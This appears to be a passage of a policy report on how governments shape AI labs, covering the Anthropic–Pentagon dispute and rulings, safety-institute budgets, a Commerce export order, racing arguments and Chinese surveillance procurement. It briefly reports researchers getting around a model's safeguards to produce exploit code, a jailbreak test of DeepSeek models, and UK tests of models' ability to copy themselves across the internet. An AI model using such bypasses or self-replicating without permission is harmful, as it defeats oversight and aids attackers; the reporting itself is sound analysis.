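Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments like the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military and also supply Anthropic with compute, so Hegseth's announcement threatened the company's survival. The formal notice, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower and excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's national security systems, both as a direct supplier and through contractors.

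### What each side argued

The government's main argument was that a supplier should have no say in how the military used its technology. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Officials denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation might not be able to wait for an answer.

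Officials also doubted that they could rely on Claude. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him wonder whether the company might make its software stop working. Media reports in the court record, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a pro-Trump think tank, defends the Pentagon's position. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses while the military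 depends on it.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. It believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. That objection could lapse as models improve. It objected to surveillance because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Human analysts could read only a fraction of these records, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person in a city. If that is legal, a contract for all lawful uses permits it, and Parnell's assurance doesn't cover it.

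Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto, because the government can buy elsewhere what one company won't sell for a certain purpose. The answer is weaker when no other supplier is available. In March 2026 Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. So for some months Anthropic's terms did restrict what the military could do with AI.

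### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work.

Judge Rita Lin of the District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures under the first law on 26 March, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court had found the government's evidence thin. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael argued that Anthropic had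 become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but dropped this claim when the company showed that it has no access to a model once the military is running it. The government then relied on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

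The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears cases under the 2018 law, sided with the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive acts and warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

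The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two rulings disagree about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the appeals court found that it was responding to a refused contract term. The appeals court's account explains why officials acted only after the refusal, even though Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years. It doesn't explain why Trump and Hegseth went so far beyond ending a contract. The refusal may have led to the exclusion from military systems, and anger at the company may have led to the much wider ban.

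Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by mid-November.

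For now, Anthropic can't supply the Pentagon, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors may still use it for other customers, and civilian agencies may use it too. In September, the Pentagon expected to have all its classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The separation was never complete, though. In April, Anthropic offered a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports cited by Lin named the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, among its first government users.

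### What the other labs accepted

xAI agreed to all lawful uses of its models on classified systems shortly before Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the night of 27 February, hours after the ban. Its contract also allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it protected the same two principles. The military may not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The models run only on cloud servers, where OpenAI keeps its own safeguards and has staff with security clearances.

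OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's, because it forbids only what the military's own rules already forbade. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. After public criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted this within days of banning Anthropic. It was evidently willing to accept written limits, at least when they followed existing law and came from a company it wasn't fighting in public.

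In 2018, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons after thousands of its employees objected to a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026, it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified systems for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions.

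Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and Clearinghouse lists a court brief that employees of both companies filed in their personal capacities. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal. None of this stopped the agreements, whereas protests in 2018 had led Google to give up the drone project. Staff at one lab have less power to prevent military work when three other labs will do it.

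### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in July 2026. Anthropic could replace that with about 420,000 new subscribers at $20 a month, and it probably gained some. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that people deleted ChatGPT's app at almost four times the previous day's rate. Nobody has published how many of Claude's new users went on to pay.

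Anthropic was more worried about its business customers. More than a hundred asked it about the government's measures, many of them afraid of being associated with the company, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be roughly a tenth of what Anthropic took in between April and September.

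That was a forecast by a company that needed to show the court it was being harmed. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions. But Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures within a month. Meanwhile, Amodei reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Both statements can be true, since the billions depended mostly on Hegseth's order to contractors and the reassurance was about the formal notice. The losses Anthropic has publicly documented are far below a billion dollars.

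Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $65 billion in July. It might have risen further without the dispute, but much of the growth came from coding agents, not military contracts. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and at about $1.75 trillion in November, when one designation was still in force.

### How much military money there is

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, the first year they had their own section of the budget, and $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare office alone in fiscal 2027. Most of this money would buy machines. In the 2026 request, aircraft accounted for $9.4 billion and software for about $1.2 billion, or 9%. At the same share, software would get $4.9 billion of the 2027 request. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI received all of it, that would be less than 5% of their combined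 annualized revenue in July, and other companies would win much of it.

Private investment in military technology is also growing quickly from a low level. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, puts venture funding for American and European defence startups at $7.7 billion from January to October 2025, more than double the figure for all of 2024. The largest American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, about 40 times as much.

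Military customers therefore have far more influence over specialist firms than over frontier labs. Palantir, which makes data analysis software, earned more than half of its 2025 revenue from governments. Anduril, which makes drones and the software that controls them, has few customers outside defence and border security. If the Pentagon wants swarms of cheap drones, Anduril has to build them or lose its main source of income. A frontier lab can adapt a model it has already built for everyone else, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, its version for national security users. Without military demand, the frontier labs would probably have built much the same models, while Anduril might not exist.

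This could change if investors lose patience. Bego notes growing doubts that spending on frontier AI will earn the promised returns, and suggests that governments may feel pressure to prop up the market for strategic reasons. A lab that needed government support to survive would find it much harder to refuse the government's requests.

### Buying, threatening and appealing to patriotism

The Pentagon got most of what it wanted from Anthropic through ordinary purchasing. Before anyone mentioned a supply chain risk, the company had built a special version of Claude, allowed its use in offensive cyber operations, and agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. The money was small for a frontier lab, so its wish to help the military and stay on good terms with the government probably mattered too.

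Patriotism helped bring the labs into military work. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, it argued that democracies should lead in AI. Anthropic says proudly that it was the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks and that it has "supported American warfighters since June 2024". But appeals to patriotism did not persuade Anthropic to drop its last two limits. Hegseth promised to find "a better and more patriotic service", while Amodei also appealed to patriotism when he wrote that AI can sometimes "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

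The legal threat didn't change Anthropic's position either. Its effect on the other labs is harder to judge. xAI signed before Hegseth threatened Anthropic directly, so fear of the label doesn't explain its decision well. The threat may have influenced OpenAI and Google, though both also stood to gain from a rival's removal. The larger effect may come later, if the September ruling stands. In Askell and colleagues' account of the race between labs, a regulator makes care worthwhile by penalizing labs that cut corners. Here the government penalized a lab for insisting on a precaution, which gives other labs a reason not to insist on their own.

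A company that cared only about profit would probably have signed, since it would have kept its contract and avoided a threat to billions in revenue. Three rivals received similar demands from the same customer within a few months, and all accepted. Anthropic's refusal is therefore strong evidence that founders' beliefs can outweigh a commercial incentive. However, Anthropic could act on those beliefs because so little of its income came from the military, and Palantir would have had to give up far more to do the same.

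The same test applies to the Pentagon. If it had wanted only the best AI for its forces, it could have let the contract end and moved its work to other labs, as even Lin agreed it was entitled to do. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting that he had many other vendors. He was right, and the Pentagon now has its "all lawful uses" terms because those vendors accepted them.

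## The American and British government safety institutes

While the Pentagon was buying frontier models, two much smaller government offices were testing their safety. Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up that year with £100 million. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The labs took part voluntarily, and neither institute could order them to hold a model back.

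Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025 and began to talk more about security and national advantage. If pursuing that advantage takes resources away from government AI safety work, the institutes should have shrunk or stopped studying dangers unrelated to rival countries, whereas they should have grown if it brings the work more funding.

### What the new names changed

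Britain moved first, in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at a security conference in Munich. The name signalled a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), and the government added a team to study criminal misuse. The government also said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reports that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change". In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he told Parliament that the institute would test models from every country.

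He largely kept his word. By March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up DSIT in July and moved the institute into his own office. The institute's interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, according to the AI Security Institute.

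The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed his department's institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept its voluntary testing agreements with the labs. It was to concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' models. Though founded to look for faults in American models, it was now also to argue against foreign regulations that burdened American companies.

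CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The institute's first director left in February 2025, before the renaming. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November CAISI still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Officials may pay more attention to test results they receive directly, but outsiders can no longer tell whether CAISI found a problem that the White House preferred not to disclose.

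### Two small budgets

Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024, and never approved the much larger sum that President Biden requested for the following year. For fiscal 2026 it again capped the institute's funding at $10 million, alongside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST officials put CAISI's current budget at $11.0 million and want $28.0 million for fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The institute's funding was therefore about as low before the renaming, when its name and the president both emphasised safety, as it has been since.

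The requested increase is striking because the same budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Gates and Szakal's slides list the purposes of the extra money as faster innovation, wider adoption of American AI, and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", followed by tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. House members (2026) who wanted more money for NIST's AI testing also argued that it would help maintain America's "edge". The White House science adviser agreed that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). A House committee voted in June to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In Washington, rivalry with China has become an argument for funding tests, though Congress has not yet approved the money.

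Even $28 million would be a small fraction of what the government spends on the industry. In 2025 it invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a stake of about 10%, and lent $1 billion to reopen a nuclear reactor whose power Microsoft will buy for its data centres. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, while overall federal research funding was due to fall, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The five largest American spenders plan to invest the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget about every seven minutes in 2026.

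Britain funds its institute more generously. Its 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million of the £2 billion set aside for AI, or 12%, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Up to £500 million of the same £2 billion is for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British firms. If the £240 million covers three or four years, the institute gets £60–80 million a year, or roughly $80–107 million. That is seven to ten times CAISI's budget, though Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's.

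This is hard to reconcile with the idea that countries spend more on safety once they can afford to, since the country with the leading labs spends less than the one without them. A more likely explanation is that Britain has little to lose from caution. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, so tougher tests mostly delay foreign companies' products. A good testing institute also gives Britain early access to American models, and influence that it could not get by building its own. Britain, too, may be pursuing national advantage, in a way that happens to fund safety work.

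In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a package that included £621 million in itemised spending, of which £415 million went to security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Biosecurity received the most, at £165 million, and two cybersecurity programmes shared £130 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources to a new biosecurity laboratory, so some of the government's safety work will depend on companies whose models it tests.

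Neither government pays for much outside research on how to control AI. The British institute lists over £15 million in grants. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million fund for work on misuse and system failures, which the UK government promoted partly as a way to speed up AI adoption by building public confidence. Its largest scheme for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) is the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. Some of that money comes from charities and from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The £27 million is about 2–4% of what Anthropic probably spends in a year on compute for safety research. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and a philanthropic partner awarded $10.9 million in 2023 for research on safe machine learning.

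### What the AI Action Plan pays for

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan lists about 90 actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It sets priorities for agencies but contains no budget, so Congress would have to provide the money.

Most of the actions concern competition. They include faster permits for data centres and power plants, support for chip factories, help for companies that export American AI, and a push to steer federal money away from states with strict AI laws. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) finds that federal AI contracts have grown significantly and partly match the plan.

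The plan's safety actions are fewer but not trivial. It directs CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, and calls for checks on who orders synthetic DNA. It also proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding how models work, keeping them under control and making them harder to trick. The plan justifies this programme by saying that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood, which makes the models hard to use in defence. It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

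A state that wants power over its rivals may still have a reason to study how to control AI models, because a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions makes a poor weapon. This is a reason to make models reliable at military tasks, but a much weaker reason to slow development when nobody knows whether the next model will be controllable.

### Which dangers attract money

Work on cyberattacks and biological weapons fits well within a security budget because both threats involve an enemy and the state already has agencies to deal with them. Evaluators can also set fairly clear tests, such as whether a model can break into a practice network, and protecting a power grid from hackers doesn't require anyone to slow the domestic AI industry.

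Loss of control fits less well with a focus on national security. It can happen without an enemy and may begin in a country's own best laboratory, and one obvious remedy, taking more time over development, reduces the lead that the government wants. Emotional dependence on a chatbot or bad advice from one may hurt millions of people without weakening the state against a rival. Governments tend to leave such harm to consumer law and the courts, as in the cases against Character.AI.

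CAISI's output fits this explanation closely. Its best-known evaluation, from September 2025, examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models. Both users and American companies have good reason to want these results published. Gates and Szakal's list of work for CAISI in 2027 includes cyber, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress, but not loss of control or harm to users.

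The British institute fits less well, because it also studies risks that can arise without a foreign attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. Success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The report also included a survey in which a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year. The institute has also studied how chatbots persuade people, in experiments published in the journal *Science*.

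One explanation is that the institute recruited many of its researchers when its name still included "safety", and they kept their interests. The newer funding is more focused on security. Biosecurity alone received more in October than the institute did. No named programme in the package deals with loss of control or harm to users, although part of the institute's £120 million may go towards those problems.

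### The government withdraws Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced a frontier model off the market, which the institutes could not do. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

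On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company without first publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on specific exports. Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) explains that the regulation applies only when there is an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review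 points out that nobody had settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

The four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the evidence and asked whether models from other companies could do the same things. They also asked whether the department had followed the law's requirements for public notice and consultation between agencies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law didn't require one.

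Anthropic says that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept very little from foreign hackers. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

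In a letter on 26 June, Commerce allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

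Lutnick said the approval would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, so concern about cyberattacks probably played a large part in the order against Anthropic. Punishment may also have been a motive, since Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court at the time.

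The episode shows that a government set on leading in AI will sometimes hold back its own companies' best model. That goal also shaped the order, which on paper left all American citizens, including criminals, free to use Fable 5. A regulator concerned with protecting the public would more likely have tested the model before release and applied the same standard to every lab. No American law provided for that, so officials used the security powers they had.

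### Why a lead might buy caution

People who want the United States to stay ahead often give safety as their reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country six months ahead of its rival can pause for five months and still be first, but a country with no lead falls behind if it pauses for a month. The pause would also come when it was most useful, because researchers could study the dangerous systems directly, with help from AI. The leader could then offer its rivals a safety agreement, and would have bargaining power because it had something they wanted.

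Amodei's version of the argument, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, answers some common objections. He wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, which would lengthen the lead by slowing the rival, without a leading lab having to go faster. He also wants a rule for using that lead. Independent evaluators would have to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

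Amodei's other reason, which has less to do with safety, is that he thinks a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like a medieval army facing modern soldiers, and that a dictatorship with the best AI might never fall. Anyone who believes this will accept a good deal of risk to stay ahead. The chip controls he recommends would also hurt foreign competitors of the company he runs, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

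### The case against racing

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum replied in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in any country's interest. They think it makes catastrophe more likely and takes time away from safety research. Winning may also bring less than supporters of racing hope, they argue, because a lead in AI might not let one state dominate the others. They think cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

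In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) extend the case by describing three dangers: the other side might win, the race might cause a war, and both sides might lose control of what they build. A state that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage has a motive to attack first, especially if it sees that the rival's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. They think such an attack between nuclear powers is hard to imagine at present, but not impossible. They also expect more secrecy and less joint research on safety.

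They argue that Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without attacking, and then accepted American terms or lost a confrontation with tolerable damage. American leaders would also have to care enough about safety to use the lead for it. And an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that the argument for racing undermines itself, because if superintelligence brings the decisive power that makes the race worth winning, it also gives rivals a reason to go to war and makes a loss of control far more dangerous.

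The critics sometimes overstate their case. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. This fairly describes its speeches but leaves out the control research in the Action Plan. Their alternative also has an obvious weakness, because an agreement needs verification, which states may refuse. They concede this and suggest that countries could still share safety research if everything else failed.

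### The size of the lead, and who spends it

Both sides could accept most of each other's reasoning and still disagree about three facts. One is the size of the American lead. The AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The comparison covers one skill and only public models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter. But the measured gap is well below the 12-month delay that reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47% in Gan's model.

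A single lab cannot use its country's whole lead to pause development. If OpenAI is six months ahead of every Chinese company but two weeks ahead of Anthropic, it can pause for only two weeks before an American rival passes it. American labs can use the full six months only if the US government can make them all slow down together, and in June 2026 it had only improvised powers over individual releases.

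It is also unclear whether a country that leads in AI will give up some of its lead for safety. The United States has been ahead since both institutes opened, and its safety institute's budget has hardly changed in that time. The Fable 5 order restricted customers' access to Anthropic's model for 18 days, which is about 8–15% of a lead of 4 to 7 months. But it did not require Anthropic to stop training the model's successor, so it may not have shortened the American lead at all.

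The last disagreement is over whether racing shortens the lead. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and quote another scholar's view that American actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that it is. If they are right, loud American talk of winning could provoke China into racing. The narrower gap in cybersecurity is compatible with this, but Chinese labs could also have narrowed it by copying published methods or training on American models' answers.

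The US government has also deliberately shortened its lead. Rendall and colleagues note that it repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government would have little reason to do this whether it wanted a lead to give itself time to be cautious or only wanted to win. Nvidia had a strong reason to want looser controls, because it earns money on every chip it sells.

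## The Chinese state as customer and planner

Americans who argue for keeping a lead in AI assume that China is racing towards the same goal. The Chinese state's purchases, subsidies and bans are better evidence of its aims than speeches on either side. The state's purchases of facial recognition are the best-measured case of a government changing what AI companies build, because China's finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts and companies have to register new software.

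### What police forces bought after protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined three sets of records. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. Among almost 3 million government contracts, they found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had awarded to facial recognition companies. They also counted the software that 7,837 such companies had registered.

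They then compared each prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) with itself in other quarters, which removes lasting differences between prefectures, such as wealth. Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest, but only slightly more in the quarters before it. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, or roughly 18 incidents in a quarter, led to about 0.7 more contracts (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. Since most prefectures had far fewer than 18 incidents, a single small protest hardly changed what the police bought.

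Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, such as a local boom that brought in migrants and tax revenue. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate the effect of protests. Suppose people in many cities are ready to protest on the same day, but a thunderstorm keeps them at home in one city. The storm has no obvious connection with police budgets, so if police in the dry cities buy more facial recognition in the next quarter than police in the stormy city, the protests are the likely reason. The researchers used a computer to select the most useful predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations with unrest elsewhere in China that day.

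This method gave a larger effect of 0.35–0.38 standard deviations, but the estimate depends partly on how the data are randomly split. Across 100 splits, the median was 0.24. The weather also predicts little without the information about unrest elsewhere. The lower figure of about 0.2 is therefore safer.

The purchases seem to have helped the police limit protests. Weather that usually leads to protests had about a quarter less effect where security agencies owned one standard deviation more facial recognition, and half as much effect where they had also bought more cameras. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals made no clear difference. This part of the study is weaker, because police who buy a lot of AI may also arrest more organisers or recruit more informers, and the data don't include either.

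### What the contracts did for the companies

After its first security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company released about 10 more software products over two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of them were for commercial customers, such as shops that want to recognise shoppers. Companies that won contracts had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, which is some evidence that the contracts caused the increase.

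The size of the effect is less certain. Companies with security contracts released 9.8 more products than companies that won contracts from other government bodies in places with equal unrest. When Beraja and colleagues adjusted for company size and contract value, the difference fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant. When they used the weather to predict unrest, the adjusted difference was 4.1 and statistically significant. They think the adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because a contract helps a company partly by bringing in money.

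Another reason for the increase is access to data. A company developing facial recognition needs many pictures of the same people from different angles, and Chinese police have them. One 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang Province required a system that could handle at least 30 million faces. Once a company has trained a model on these pictures, it can adapt the model for other customers.

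Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested this by comparing companies with security contracts in prefectures with many surveillance cameras per person to companies with security contracts in prefectures with few. Since both groups had police customers, the comparison largely controls for the benefits of money, reputation and political connections. After three years, the companies with contracts in high-camera prefectures had released 1.9 more commercial products (20% of their earlier output) and 2.9 more government products (52%) than the others.

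Companies with contracts in places with few cameras also released 5.8 more commercial products over those three years. The extra data therefore account for about a quarter of the total commercial increase after a data-rich contract. The rest came from what any police contract provides, including some data.

Before the contracts, companies in places with many cameras were older and richer than those in places with fewer, though the two groups' output had followed similar paths. Both studies count products without measuring their quality. The program that sorted software into commercial and government products was right only 72% of the time, so the counts for each type are less reliable than the totals.

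These studies do not show what China gave up. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered, but they looked only at facial recognition companies, so they would have missed any engineers whom police contracts drew away from medical imaging. The studies do suggest that a different aim could have produced different AI. If a health ministry had bought software on the same scale and let companies train on hospital scans under strict privacy rules, they might well have produced more medical AI.

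The results may also not apply to today's language models, which learn mostly from text. Police video is of little use to a company building a coding agent. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's AI progress comes mainly from repression.

### State investors choose companies too

Later research examined the state as an investor. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that government funds backed AI companies with weaker records than those private funds chose, and that these companies then grew faster. Private investors tended to follow the government. Among companies that received both kinds of funding, 71% received government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, which also says it is unclear whether the resulting innovation justifies the cost.

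This suggests that officials select which companies survive long enough for private investors to notice them. But government funds may invest when companies are younger, in which case they would come first even if private investors ignored their choices. Small companies can also have high percentage growth because they start from very little.

*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) found that state venture funds had expanded rapidly since 2014 and eventually grew faster than private ones. State funds invest in broadly the same industries as private funds but put more into manufacturing. This gives Chinese founders who are raising money some reason to propose factory robots instead of chatbots.

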